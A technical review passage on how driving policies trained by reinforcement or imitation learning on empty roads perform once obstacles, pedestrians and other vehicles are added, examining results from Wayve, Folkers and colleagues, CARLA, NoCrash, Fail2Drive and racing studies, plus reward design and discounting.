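# How driving policies learned on empty roads cope with obstacles and other road users

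## How a car learns to follow an empty road

A self-driving car must turn sensor readings into steering and speed commands many times a second. Engineers have mostly divided this job among separate programs that find the lane and the objects around the car, predict where those objects will go, plan a path, and operate the wheel and pedals to follow it. Another approach, which dates back to a 1989 lane-following neural network called ALVINN, replaces some or all of those programs with a single function that a computer learns from data. Researchers call this function a policy. It takes the car's observations as input and outputs a driving command. In recent work, it is nearly always a neural network.

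Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a policy improves by trial and error, had its first successes with real cars on empty roads. Keeping to a lane is a narrow skill that a policy can learn in minutes of practice. But a policy trained only on empty roads has had no chance to learn to slow down for the parked vans, cyclists and pedestrians stepping off the kerb that are found on public roads. How badly it copes with them, and what further training could do about it, depends a good deal on what it learned on the empty road.

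### Trial, error and reward

Kiran, Sobh and colleagues (2020) set out the standard vocabulary in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. At each time step, the policy receives an observation, such as a camera image, and issues an action, such as turning the wheel slightly. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the result. An episode is a run of these steps from a starting point to some ending condition. Nobody tells the policy which action was right. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, and it has to try some actions that may turn out badly to discover which ones lead to higher rewards.

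Rewards further in the future count for less. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, training maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one, and a reward fifty steps away for about half of one percent. Low values produce what Kiran and colleagues call myopic behaviour.

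Reinforcement learning on a car normally runs in closed loop, meaning the policy's actions determine what it observes next. If the car drifts left, the next image shows the road from too far left, and the policy has to deal with that.

Imitation learning needs neither a reward nor trial and error. A human or an expert program drives while the car records observations and commands, and the training algorithm fits a policy that reproduces the commands. This is safe and uses data efficiently at the start. But good drivers seldom get into trouble, so their recordings hold few examples of recovering from it. When the policy makes a small error, the car ends up somewhere the driver never was, the next command is less reliable, and the errors compound. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) argues that more recordings alone do not solve this problem. A policy trained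 with reinforcement learning can learn to correct its own mistakes, but it has to make them first, so a real car needs a person ready to take over. Reinforcement learning also requires somebody to define a reward that captures good driving.

### Steering by six numbers

Work on real cars began with a much simpler observation than a camera image. Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp (2007), in *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes*, reported that a neural network learned to steer a car in under 20 minutes using only data from the car, without a simulator or a model of how the car responds. According to Riedmiller's lecture slides, *Neural Reinforcment Learning for Control*, the policy received six numbers: the car's distance from the desired track, the rate at which that distance was changing, the speed of the rear wheels, the error in heading, a measure of yaw rate (how fast the car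 was turning) and the current steering angle. Its only action was to change the steering angle.

Riedmiller's version used penalties to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. Every step carried a penalty of 0.01 unless the car was within 5 cm of the track and the policy made no steering change. Straying more than half a metre counted as failure and carried a penalty of 1. The network learned to estimate the total future penalty of each possible steering change in each situation, and the car then made the change with the lowest estimate. To reduce driving time, the method stored every step and refitted the network to all of them together, so that new experience did not overwrite old. A separate fall-back controller was available during learning, and four people rode in the car.

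The result was smooth steering along a given line, a real control problem but one in which obstacles could play no part. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2007 task as following a GPS trajectory in an obstacle-free environment. A pedestrian walking onto the track would not have changed any of the six numbers.

### Learning to drive from one camera

Kendall and colleagues at Wayve replaced the six numbers with the picture from a single forward-facing camera on the roof of a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle weighing about 500 kg. The policy also received the car's speed and steering angle. It output a steering angle and a target speed, and a conventional controller worked the throttle to reach that speed.

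The reward was forward speed, which adds up over time to distance, so the policy earned more the further it drove before the episode ended. An episode ended when the safety driver in the car took over or the car went faster than 10 km/h. The reward had no penalty term, although Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reported at the time that the algorithm "punished" the car for its mistakes. The only loss from a mistake was the distance the car would otherwise have gone on to drive.

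The learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradients, uses two networks. One, the actor, is the policy itself. The other, the critic, estimates how much discounted reward will follow from taking action a in situation s, and training pushes its estimates towards

Q(s, a) = r + γ(1 − d) Q(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the situation that follows, π(s′) is the action the actor would take there, and d is 1 if the episode ended at that step and 0 otherwise. The safety driver's judgement affects the policy only through d. When the driver takes over, d becomes 1 and the second term becomes 0. The critic therefore learns to assign low values to situations and actions that tend to precede a takeover, such as steering outwards near the edge of the lane, and the actor shifts towards actions with higher values.

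The car also has to try actions other than those its current policy would choose in order to find better ones, so the system added random noise to the commands during training. The noise changed gradually and drifted back towards zero, partly so that the safety driver could anticipate what the car would do. More variable noise would have covered more situations but made the ride less comfortable.

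The team did much of the tuning beforehand in a simulator that generated random country roads, where the policy learned to follow a lane within ten episodes. They then used the best settings on the car, including a discount factor of 0.9. The paper equates the value of a situation with the average distance the car travels before an infraction, but that is true only without discounting. With a factor of 0.9, training mostly maximised the distance covered in the next twenty or so steps, a short horizon for a car that might have to brake for something far ahead.

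### What the car achieved

Kendall and colleagues compared two versions of the learner on a 250 m stretch of private road. The first worked directly from the image's pixels. The second worked from a short list of numbers produced by a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into such a list and rebuild the image from it. They trained the autoencoder during the experiment, on five episodes of random driving. For comparison, they also tested pure random noise and a "zero policy" that drove straight ahead at constant speed.

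| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Takeovers on the 250 m road | Metres per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | none | none | none | 34 | 7.35 |
| Straight ahead, constant speed | none | none | none | 11 | 22.7 |
| Learned from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 | 143.2 |
| Learned with autoencoder | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 | not given |

After 11 episodes and about 15 minutes of training, the version with the autoencoder drove the whole road without a takeover. It had covered less than the length of that road in training. The 15 minutes include the pauses between episodes, when the car's computer spent about 25 seconds updating the networks while the safety driver steered back to the middle of the lane.

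The two baselines show that the task was not trivial, since a car that held its wheel straight needed rescuing every 23 m, but they show little else. The figures are each method's best result on a single road, which was also the road where the car had trained. The pixel version's 143.2 m per takeover is odd. For both baselines the figure is 250 m divided by the number of takeovers, which would give 250 m for a single takeover. Perhaps the takeover came at 143 m, but the paper does not explain the figure. The autoencoder's advantage is mainly that it needed 11 training episodes instead of 35. The team had found little advantage in it in the simulator, and they attribute the difference to the greater visual complexity of real images.

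The claim to be the first deep reinforcement learning agent to drive a real car depends on the word "deep", because Riedmiller's network had steered one more than a decade earlier. The advance was learning from an image, with no GPS track to follow and a reward that did not require measuring the car's position in its lane.

### Other drivers and the undo button

Unlike a simulator, a real road cannot be reset automatically after a failed episode, so the safety driver controlled the experiment with four commands. "Train" let the car drive with exploration noise and update its networks. "Test" ran the current policy unchanged. "Undo" discarded an episode and restored the networks to their state before it began. "Done" ended the experiment.

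Undo existed because an episode may end for reasons unrelated to how well the car is driving. In Kendall and colleagues' experiments, the common reason was that other drivers wanted to use the road. Even this private road was not always empty, and when another driver arrived, the safety driver took over and the system deleted the episode.

Discarding the episode was the right decision for teaching a car to follow a lane. Had it stayed in, the critic would have learned that a good steering angle led to a takeover, and the lane-following would have suffered. But the takeover in front of another vehicle was also the only event in the experiment that carried information about other vehicles. The camera images showed other vehicles, which Riedmiller's six numbers did not, and the policy controlled its own speed, so it was able to stop. But the training data contained no case in which the presence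 of a vehicle affected the reward. Because the experiment removed traffic from the training data by design, the policy's reaction to a car ahead was whatever a network fitted to empty lanes happened to produce.

### What the reward leaves out

The car is rewarded for forward speed, so it can learn about its destination, a comfortable ride or the distance to the nearest object only through the safety driver, who takes over when something looks wrong. That makes the reward very general. If drivers reliably took over before the car reached a pedestrian, the reward would in principle cover pedestrians too. In practice, learning that way would take many near misses with real people, each ending when the driver brakes.

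Kendall and colleagues preferred this to a hand-made reward, such as one for staying near the centre of the lane, because a system trained on a hand-made reward can only be as good as the human intuition behind it. They acknowledged that their reward ignores navigation goals, and that a policy could collect more of it by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain. They also called it "incredibly sparse", and expected the training signal to weaken as the car improved and takeovers became rarer. During those first 11 episodes, a takeover or other ending came about every 18 m, but a car that needed help once in a thousand kilometres would have to drive that far for each such signal.

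Wayve's researchers also doubted their image compression. It used an autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the picture without giving extra weight to the parts that matter for driving. They thought the reward and the episode endings would have to supply that information, and that a good model would also need some memory, since a reward may depend on something the camera saw many steps before. They still judged the framework general enough to scale to harder driving tasks with more data, more vehicles and larger models. Folkers, Rick and Büskens (2019), who trained their own policy in a simulator before putting it on a real car, were less sure. In *Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they observed that Wayve's method worked at low speed and away from real obstacles, and might be difficult to extend to more general situations.

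Wayve soon changed its approach. Its *Learned urban driving* (2019) describes a system that learned by imitating 30 hours of human driving around Cambridge, much of it in traffic. The company ran the system for 35 km on two urban routes that were not in the training data, and in separate trials a pace car forced it to stop. Because most driving is straight and uneventful, a model trained on the recordings as they were would just drive straight at the average speed, so the engineers had to rebalance the data. Wayve concluded that a robust policy would need to learn from both demonstrations and mistakes.

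Most developers now start by training a policy to imitate large amounts of recorded human driving. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as mainly a way to refine a policy that can already drive. Some researchers instead train policies in simulation alongside copies of themselves. Wayve now uses tens of petabytes of data together with synthetic video of near-collisions and unpredictable pedestrians, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*.

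## How much performance falls when traffic is added

To measure what a policy loses by training on empty roads, researchers need to train one policy with obstacles and another without them, keep everything else the same, and test both among obstacles. Few have done this. Most published figures compare one policy's performance on empty and busy roads, and that policy had usually already trained in traffic. Such figures measure how hard traffic is rather than the effect of training without it.

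### Parked cars in a parking lot

Folkers and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained two policies in a simulated parking lot. DRIVER had to reach a target position at a set speed, and STOPPER had to come to a halt there. They trained each policy twice, once with other vehicles in the way and once with no obstacles except the edges of the drivable area. All four versions then attempted 10,000 randomly generated tasks with other vehicles present. An attempt ended when the car reached its target, hit something, exceeded 12 km/h or reached the 25-second time limit.

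| Policy | Obstacle vehicles in training | Reached target | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVER | yes | 90.7% | 6.1% | 3.2% |
| DRIVER | no | 87.5% | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| STOPPER | yes | 80.8% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| STOPPER | no | 82.9% | 14.5% | 2.6% |

Folkers and colleagues concluded that training without obstacles gave policies of "similar quality". It also cut the maximum training time from 15 hours to 9, because the simulator no longer had to compute the car's view of its surroundings in detail. By success rate they are right. (They also write that DRIVER did even better without obstacle training, but in their table that is true of STOPPER.)

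Without obstacle training, collisions rose by about 70% for DRIVER and by about a quarter for STOPPER. Over 10,000 attempts, gaps of three or four percentage points are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of tasks. However, the paper gives figures for only one policy of each kind, and a second training run might have produced different results.

Success rates hardly changed because the policies trained without obstacles ran out of time less often. When STOPPER was trained this way, its timeouts fell by about five points and its collisions rose by three, so its success rate went up. Presumably the policies that had met obstacles in training were more hesitant around them. Success rate is a poor measure of driving near other people because it counts waiting too long and hitting a parked van as equal failures.

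Folkers and colleagues add that many of the failures came from starts where the car was already moving towards an obstacle it could not avoid, and where a real car would have made an emergency stop. Excluding these starts would make the absolute collision rates less alarming, but it would make the comparison worse for the policies trained without obstacles, because unavoidable collisions add the same number to both sides of it. If 5% of the starts had been like this, DRIVER's avoidable collisions would have risen from about 1% to more than 5%.

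Even so, this is a small loss for policies that had never encountered an obstacle, and the set-up explains much of why. Each policy received seven numbers describing the car and its target, and a coarse grid of its surroundings in which every cell held −1, 0 or 1. The paper does not define these values, but they had to cover free space, blocked space and the target, so a parked car and the edge of the lot presumably had the same value. A policy that had learned to keep away from edges had therefore already learned most of what it needed to keep away from cars. In one example, Folkers and colleagues examined which parts of the grid most affected a STOPPER trained without obstacles, and the car blocking its lane was among them.

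Folkers and colleagues also assumed that all other vehicles were static, and the grid could not represent movement, so the policy never had to predict where anything was going. The car drove at only 12 km/h and, with the gentle braking the policy could command, needed about 4.5 m to stop, roughly its own length.

The group then combined a DRIVER and a STOPPER on a real Volkswagen Passat with laser scanners. The car circled a parking lot five times. It steered around an obstacle in its lane and stopped in front of a blockage. The paper does not report whether these two policies had trained with obstacles, so the drive does not show how much, if at all, training without them reduces performance.

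### Arriving in spite of collisions

Much of the evidence on moving road users comes from CARLA, an open-source simulator of city streets. Its cars keep to their lanes and obey traffic lights, and its pedestrians mostly use the pavements but may cross the road anywhere. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator and compared three ways of driving in it. One was a conventional pipeline with separate programs for perception, planning and control. The other two were neural networks, one trained to imitate about 14 hours of recorded driving and the other trained by reinforcement learning over about 12 days of simulated driving.

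Each system had to reach destinations around a town, first on empty streets and then with cars and pedestrians added. The average trip was 770 m in the town where the systems had trained and 360 m in a smaller, unfamiliar one. These are the percentages of trips completed:

| System | Training town, empty | Training town, with traffic | New town and weather, empty | New town and weather, with traffic |
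|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional pipeline | 80 | 77 | 47 | 44 |
| Imitation learning | 86 | 83 | 44 | 42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

For the two systems that could drive at all, traffic seemed to cost two or three points. An unfamiliar town cost them far more.

The drop is small mostly because of how trips were scored. Dosovitskiy and colleagues counted a trip as a success if the car arrived within the time it would take at an average speed of 10 km/h. They logged collisions but let the trip continue. When a car hit a pedestrian, the simulator removed the pedestrian from the car's path and placed a new one somewhere else.

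The imitation system collided often despite its success rate of 83% in the training town. There it hit another car every 3.3 km on average, a stationary object every 5.4 km and a pedestrian every 6.4 km, or about one collision for every two trips of average length. In the new town and weather, the same calculation gives more than two collisions per trip. The number of separate crashes may be somewhat lower, because a violation that lasted longer than two seconds was counted more than once.

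The reinforcement learning system hit a pedestrian only about once every 18 km in the training town, close to the conventional pipeline's figure. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that the large penalty for such collisions may be the reason. But the system hit another car about every 600 m and completed only 7% of its trips, so it did not handle traffic well. The imitation system's training data contained few examples of braking or swerving for a pedestrian, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues doubted that simply making such events more common would solve the problem.

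### Counting a collision as a failure

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) introduced NoCrash, a stricter test in the CARLA simulator. The car drives 25 routes at each of three traffic levels, called empty, regular and dense. It fails a route if it runs out of time or if a collision exceeds a set force.

The best policy tested learned by imitating a program with privileged observation, meaning that the program had access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian in the simulator. The program slowed for a pedestrian less than 15 m away and stopped for one within 5 m. The policy learned from 10 hours of this driving, all recorded in one town. Its own input was one camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next junction".

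In the town where it was trained, the policy completed 97% of routes on empty roads, 83% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, it completed 90%, 56% and 24%. On empty roads, its completion rate was only seven points lower in the new surroundings. Going from empty roads to dense traffic lowered the rate by 55 points in the training town and 66 in the new one.

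Codevilla and colleagues also ran the policy on the 2017 test, where adding traffic lowered its success rate from 95% to 92% in the training town and from 92% to 90% in the new town and weather. The two tests differ mostly in whether a collision counts as a failure, although the 2017 test also had fewer road users. The other systems they tested on NoCrash did no better. The success rate of an earlier imitation policy fell from 79% on empty roads to 21% in dense traffic in the training town, and from 24% to 2% in the new town and weather.

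Most of the policy's failures were collisions. In dense traffic in the training town, 24% of its routes ended in a collision with a pedestrian and 18% in a collision with a vehicle, while only about 1% ran out of time. Another 13% ended in a collision with some other object, such as a wall or pole, compared with about 1% on the same roads when empty. Codevilla and colleagues do not explain this increase. Perhaps the policy steered badly when other vehicles filled its view.

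These scores come from a policy that had never trained on empty roads. Its training recordings came from a town with 30 to 70 other vehicles and 50 to 100 pedestrians, and its teacher had braked for them. NoCrash therefore measures how hard traffic is for a policy trained in it, not the effect of leaving traffic out of training, which could well be larger.

The amount of traffic in training matters for interpreting the scores. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (Behl, Chitta and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of other road users in the new town as 65 in regular traffic and 220 in dense traffic. The town has 1.4 km of road, so there were about 46 road users per kilometre in regular traffic and 157 in dense traffic. The training recordings had between 28 and 59 per kilometre. Regular traffic was therefore about as busy as in training, while dense traffic was nearly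 three times as busy as the most crowded recording. The fall from 90% to 56% happened at a traffic density the policy had trained on, but in a town that was new to it. Part of the further fall to 24% may be because the policy had never encountered such dense traffic.

Training on 100 hours of the same kind of recordings instead of 10 did not improve the policy's driving in dense traffic. Its score stayed at about 42% in the training town and dropped to 13% in the new town and weather. Codevilla and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the data, and also noticed that the policy reacted better to car models and colours that were common in its training data. Part of the loss comes from the tendency of imitation policies to stay stopped.

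### Objections to NoCrash

The figure of 90% for empty roads in the new town and weather is doubtful. Behl and colleagues ran the best released version of Codevilla and colleagues' policy and got 71%. *SAM* (2019), a paper on a competing imitation method, reports 66% from the released code and model. Codevilla and colleagues' appendix gives 66% for the new town in familiar weather, and it would be odd if unfamiliar weather improved the driving by 24 points. If the true figure is about 70%, dense traffic in the new town still lowers performance by around 40 points, rather than 66.

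Chance in training also has a large effect. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting values and the order of its training data. One braked less and tended to run into the car in front. The other hit fewer vehicles but often stopped when there was no danger, and ran out of time. Behl and colleagues trained the same design five times on their own recordings, and its success rate in dense traffic ranged from 0% to 18%, with an average below 6%. A published score for a single trained policy may therefore reflect luck as much as a good method.

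Another objection is that dense traffic may defeat any driver. Behl and colleagues tested CARLA's own autopilot, which they used as a teacher, in the new town. The table shows the percentage of routes completed by the autopilot and by Codevilla's policy, which they also ran.

| Driver | Weather | Empty | Regular | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla's policy | familiar | 65 | 46 | 20 |
| Autopilot | familiar | 96 | 91 | 41 |
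| Codevilla's policy | new | 71 | 59 | 31 |
| Autopilot | new | 96 | 92 | 45 |

The autopilot failed more than half of the dense routes, but Behl and colleagues do not say how. Gridlock is a likely cause, since 220 road users on 1.4 km of road can block a junction until the time limit passes. If so, some routes could not be completed in time, and 45% was close to the best score available to a driver of this type. Gridlock cannot explain most of the learned policy's failures, because Codevilla and colleagues found that at least half of its dense routes in the new town and weather ended in a collision with a vehicle or pedestrian rather than a timeout.

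A fairer measure is the learned policy's score as a share of the autopilot's. In familiar weather, that share falls from about 68% on empty roads to 49% in dense traffic, but in new weather it falls only from 74% to 69%. This adjustment is crude, and the standard deviations in dense traffic are several points wide, but it suggests that the raw scores overstate how much of the loss is due to the policy. The regular setting is the better guide because the autopilot completes more than 90% of its routes there. The learned policy completes 46% to 59% of them. Later policies have scored above 90% on NoCrash, some on a newer version of the simulator.

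*SAM* makes the opposite criticism, that NoCrash is too lenient. The paper's Traffic-school test uses the same routes and weather as NoCrash but also fails the car for running a red light, entering the opposite lane or driving on the pavement. In this test, Codevilla's policy completes 11% of routes on empty roads in the training town under familiar weather, and between 0% and 2% on empty roads in unfamiliar conditions. The policy looked nearly perfect on empty roads in NoCrash, which did not count the traffic rules it broke on most of its trips.

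Under these rules, traffic sometimes raises the score. In the new town and weather, Codevilla's policy completed none of the empty routes and 7% of those in regular traffic. *SAM* attributes this kind of reversal to the simulated cars, which stop at red lights. A policy that has learned to stop behind a stationary car will then stop at the light too, without responding to the light itself.

Some of the original fall from 97% to 42% probably comes from poor lane-keeping and signal-reading that empty roads had hidden, rather than from failure to cope with other road users. Under NoCrash's rules, a car on an empty road can run a red light or drift across the centre line without penalty, but in traffic either mistake can end in a crash. Neither *SAM* nor the paper by Codevilla and colleagues separates these two causes. *SAM*'s own policy, which learned from extra labels marking objects and reasons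 to stop, did far better under the strict rules in the training town. It mostly obeyed the rules when alone, but still fell 47 points, from 90% on empty roads to 43% in dense traffic.

### Racing alone and in company

Racing makes it easier to isolate the effect of traffic, because a time trial is run on an empty track, and obstacles or opponents can then be added to the same track. Even there, the harder version with obstacles or opponents gets less attention. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (Zilly, Tani et al., 2019) describes a competition for small robot cars in a model town, with one contest for following an empty lane and another for following a lane with stationary vehicles on the road. The competition received about 2,000 entries from around 110 people, most of them for the empty lane. So few people attempted the contest with obstacles that the organisers held the final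 on the empty lane only.

The most direct racing test is *DeepRacer*, a Georgia Tech course project by Odendaal, so it deserves limited weight. Odendaal trained a policy in Amazon's simulator for small racing cars, with no other cars or obstacles, on three tracks between 17 m and 23 m long. The policy was then tested alone, among six stationary obstacles, and against three moving cars.

| Track | Alone | Six stationary obstacles | Three moving cars |
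|---|---|---|---|
| A to Z Speedway | 100% | 15% | about 50% |
| Smile Speedway | 100% | 22% | about 60% |
| Empire City | 100% | 22% | nearly 30% |

The figures are the share of laps completed. The fall is much larger than in the parking lot, although in both cases the obstacles stood still and the cars were slow.

One likely reason is that the policy had not learned to respond to obstacles. It followed the track with a pair of cameras. A laser scanner measured the distance to nearby objects, but Odendaal's description suggests that this sensor was active only in the obstacle and opponent races. If so, the part of the network that handled its readings had received no useful training. The policy could also choose only between going straight, turning left and turning right, all at the same speed, so it could not slow down. The reward included a penalty for coming close to an obstacle, but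 there were no obstacles in training.

The project has weaknesses beyond its size. Training lasted only 20,000 steps, where comparable work often uses millions, and Odendaal lists a single random seed. The reported lap times, from 92 to 431 seconds, are far too long for tracks this short at the speed the policy commanded, and Odendaal does not explain them. He also mentions laps completed among obstacles "late in training", which seems to conflict with his statement that all training was free of obstacles. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

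A stronger study, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found a similar result. It compares policies trained alone with policies trained against opponents, in races through a series of gates. In four-player races, the policies trained alone had an 85% probability of colliding at the first gate. They were still fast, and the paper notes that their higher win rate may make up for their crashes when only first place counts. A racing team might accept that tradeoff, but it is unacceptable on a public road, where arriving sooner doesn't make up for crashing.

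Training against opponents that all behave alike does not fully prepare a policy for opponents that behave differently. *Trajectory Planning Using Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Racing* (2024) trained two overtaking policies against a car that tried to block them. The first policy met one level of aggressiveness in training, and the second met three of the six levels used in the test. The second succeeded in more than 90% of its attempts at all six levels. The first did significantly worse, and all its failures were collisions.

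## Why road-following skill does not extend to obstacles

A car that follows its lane well and then hits a parked van may have failed in several ways. Its network may not have detected the van, or may have detected it without having learned to slow down for it. With a person in the road, a policy may also brake correctly and still fail because the person then does something else. Some of these failures are specific to reinforcement learning, some to imitation learning, and several come from the training data under either method. The evidence is mostly indirect. The most careful recent experiments use policies trained among other road users, which probably show these problems in a milder form than policies trained on empty roads would.

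### Objects that never appeared in training

Training adjusts each weight in a neural network in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. If an input is always zero during training, its weights therefore keep their starting values, which are usually small and random. Suppose a policy has an input that is 1 when a pedestrian is ahead and 0 otherwise. If the policy trains only on empty roads, that input is always 0. When the first pedestrian appears, the network multiplies the 1 by untrained weights, and the policy may brake, swerve or do nothing noticeable. The same thing probably happened with the laser-scanner readings in Odendaal's racing policy.

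A camera has no input that stays inactive on an empty road, since every pixel is always active. A pedestrian changes some of those pixels, and the policy responds as it learned to respond to similar pixels while keeping to the lane. Compressing the image can remove the pedestrian altogether. Kendall and colleagues trained their autoencoder on a nearly empty road to minimise the squared error per pixel. This training did little to make it encode people, and a distant person covers too few pixels to affect the error much. This is an inference from how autoencoders work, because the team did not report showing theirs a pedestrian. It applies equally to imitation, since the loss depends on what the images contained. Folkers and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using a grid that probably marked parked cars and the edge of the lot in the same way.

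*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is the best test so far of whether a policy would cope if it received the exact position of every object. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something that CARLA's standard scenarios lack, such as hay bales across the road or an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. Seven recent policies, all of which had learned from demonstrations, drove both routes. Their success rates fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes. The success rate of a rule-based driver, which the team had extended to handle the new scenarios, fell by only 1.8%, so the routes were passable.

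Part of the loss in performance came from perception. TransFuser++, a policy with a camera and a laser scanner, failed to detect unfamiliar objects blocking its lane and drove into them, even though they showed up clearly in the scanner data. On a fully blocked road, it detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to continue at full speed.

The simulator gave a policy called PlanT 2.0 the exact position of every object, so the policy did not have to detect anything. Its combined score, which averages success rate with a measure that deducts points for infractions, still fell by 25%, more than any other policy's. On fully blocked roads, it fell by about 70%.

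In an earlier paper, *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) edited this policy's list of objects and recorded how its planned path changed. At a construction site, the policy responded to the traffic cones and ignored the large warning sign in front of them. When they moved the whole site into the opposite lane, the policy still swerved as if the site were in its own. When they removed the cones and left the sign blocking the lane, it drove straight on. They attribute this to the small variety of obstacles in CARLA, where changing lanes in response to cones nearly always worked. In *Fail2Drive*, removing the cones reduced the policy's score at such sites from 100 to 0.

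These policies had at least encountered some obstacles in training. Where they had no suitable response, they usually kept following the lane, which is all that a policy trained on an empty road learns to do. Braking carried over better than steering. The combined score of the four strongest policies fell by 7.2% when an unfamiliar object required the car only to slow or stop, by about 34% when the car had to steer around the object, and by about 54% when the situation called for an unfamiliar manoeuvre, such as waiting behind people walking along the road. Deer and zebras, which have long visible legs, were more likely to trigger braking than pigs or crocodiles, presumably because they look more like pedestrians.

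### When a crash costs almost nothing

A policy that detects a pedestrian perfectly still needs a reward that favours stopping. Suppose a car earns reward only for speed, as Kendall's did, and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. It is travelling at 10 m/s when a pedestrian steps out 13.3 m ahead. That is exactly the distance it needs to stop, because it covers 5 m in the 0.5 seconds before the brakes act and another 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 m while braking at 6 m/s². If it stops, it has to wait three seconds before driving on.

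Let one unit be the reward for a single step at full speed. If the car does not brake, it hits the pedestrian after 1.33 seconds, having collected 13 full steps of reward:

(1 − γ¹³)/(1 − γ)

If the car brakes, it earns the full reward for six steps, then a reward that falls by 0.06 per step until it stops, then nothing while it waits. From step 52 it is at full speed again, and the discounted rewards from then on total γ⁵²/(1 − γ).

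| Discount factor γ | Drive on | Stop, wait, continue | Part earned after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 12.2 | 72.2 | 59.3 |

The car covers the same 13.3 m whether it stops or runs the pedestrian over, so the only benefit of stopping is the driving it can do afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the driving after the wait is worth 4% of a single step, and running the pedestrian over scores very slightly higher than stopping. With a discount factor of 0.99, stopping scores about six times as high as running the pedestrian over.

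In this simplified example, each step's reward depends on the speed at its start, the crash ends the episode without a penalty, the car returns to full speed instantly, and the road then stays clear. The near-tie at 0.9 is also partly due to rounding. With much finer time steps and the same discounting per second, driving on comes out about 4% ahead. Kendall and colleagues used a factor of 0.9 and ran their policy ten times a second, but they capped the car at 10 km/h, a speed from which it would have stopped in about 2 m under the same assumptions.

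The flaw is easy to fix in this case, because a crash penalty equal to the reward for two steps of driving would make stopping the better choice even with a discount factor of 0.9. But the penalty must still be large enough after discounting. At 30 m/s the car needs 90 m to stop, so it must decide to brake three seconds before impact, when a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the penalty to about 4% of its size.

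Omissions of this kind are common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and provides checks for faulty rewards. One check is whether the reward leaves out an outcome that people care about, which would then have no effect on the reward. Another is whether a paper reports its discount factor and time step. This matters because, in the example, changing only the discount factor reversed which action was better.

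They also found that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the lane centre or not changing lanes, as well as outcomes. These extra rewards speed up learning on an empty road but can lead to worse driving on a busy one. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Riedmiller's 2007 penalties would have been worse still, because straying more than half a metre from the track counted as failure, even to steer around a parked van.

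Imitation learning has no reward, so this cause does not apply to it directly. The recorded driver stopped for people, and the policy copies that. But training usually minimises the average difference between the recorded and predicted commands, so a braking error in front of a pedestrian counts no more than an equal error on a clear road.

### What other people will do next

Kendall and colleagues treated the current observation as enough to describe the situation for lane following. In Kiran and colleagues' terms, the task was close to a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The lane stays where the current image shows it, so earlier images add little.

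The same image of a pedestrian standing at the kerb can precede a step into the road or a wait for the car to pass. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the full state determines the odds of what comes next but the policy receives only part of that state. In *Hybrid Online POMDP Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safer Self-Driving Cars*, Pusse and Klusch define a pedestrian's state as position, speed, heading and goal. The car observes the position, unless something blocks the view, and has to work out the rest from successive observations.

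A learned policy can use a network with memory to infer where a pedestrian is going. Alternatively, a planner can keep a probability for each of the pedestrian's possible goals, update it as the pedestrian moves, and look ahead before choosing an action. Pusse and Klusch compared these two approaches, a combination of them, and a simple reactive controller in simulated scenes based on German accident records.

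| Controller | Crashes, one pedestrian | Average impact speed | Crashes, four pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 3.9% | 19 km/h | 15.2% |
| Planner alone | 3.0% | 16 km/h | 6.6% |
| Planner and learning combined | 3.0% | 14 km/h | 6.3% |
| Reactive controller | 3.3% | 5 km/h | 10.9% |

The reward is unlikely to explain the collisions, since it included a penalty of 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian and 500 for a near miss, with a discount factor of 0.98. But the results do not isolate the effect of hidden goals either. For the tests with several pedestrians, the learned policy had trained with two people crossing from the right, and in testing it mostly hit the second pedestrian coming from the left. The planner also had trouble with hidden goals. Its probabilities changed too slowly when pedestrians walked fast or in zigzags, whereas the learned policy overtook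 a zigzagging pedestrian quickly and safely.

Other road users also react to the car, which a lane never does. The standard model for this is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Each of n players chooses an action, and the next state depends on all of them:

P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

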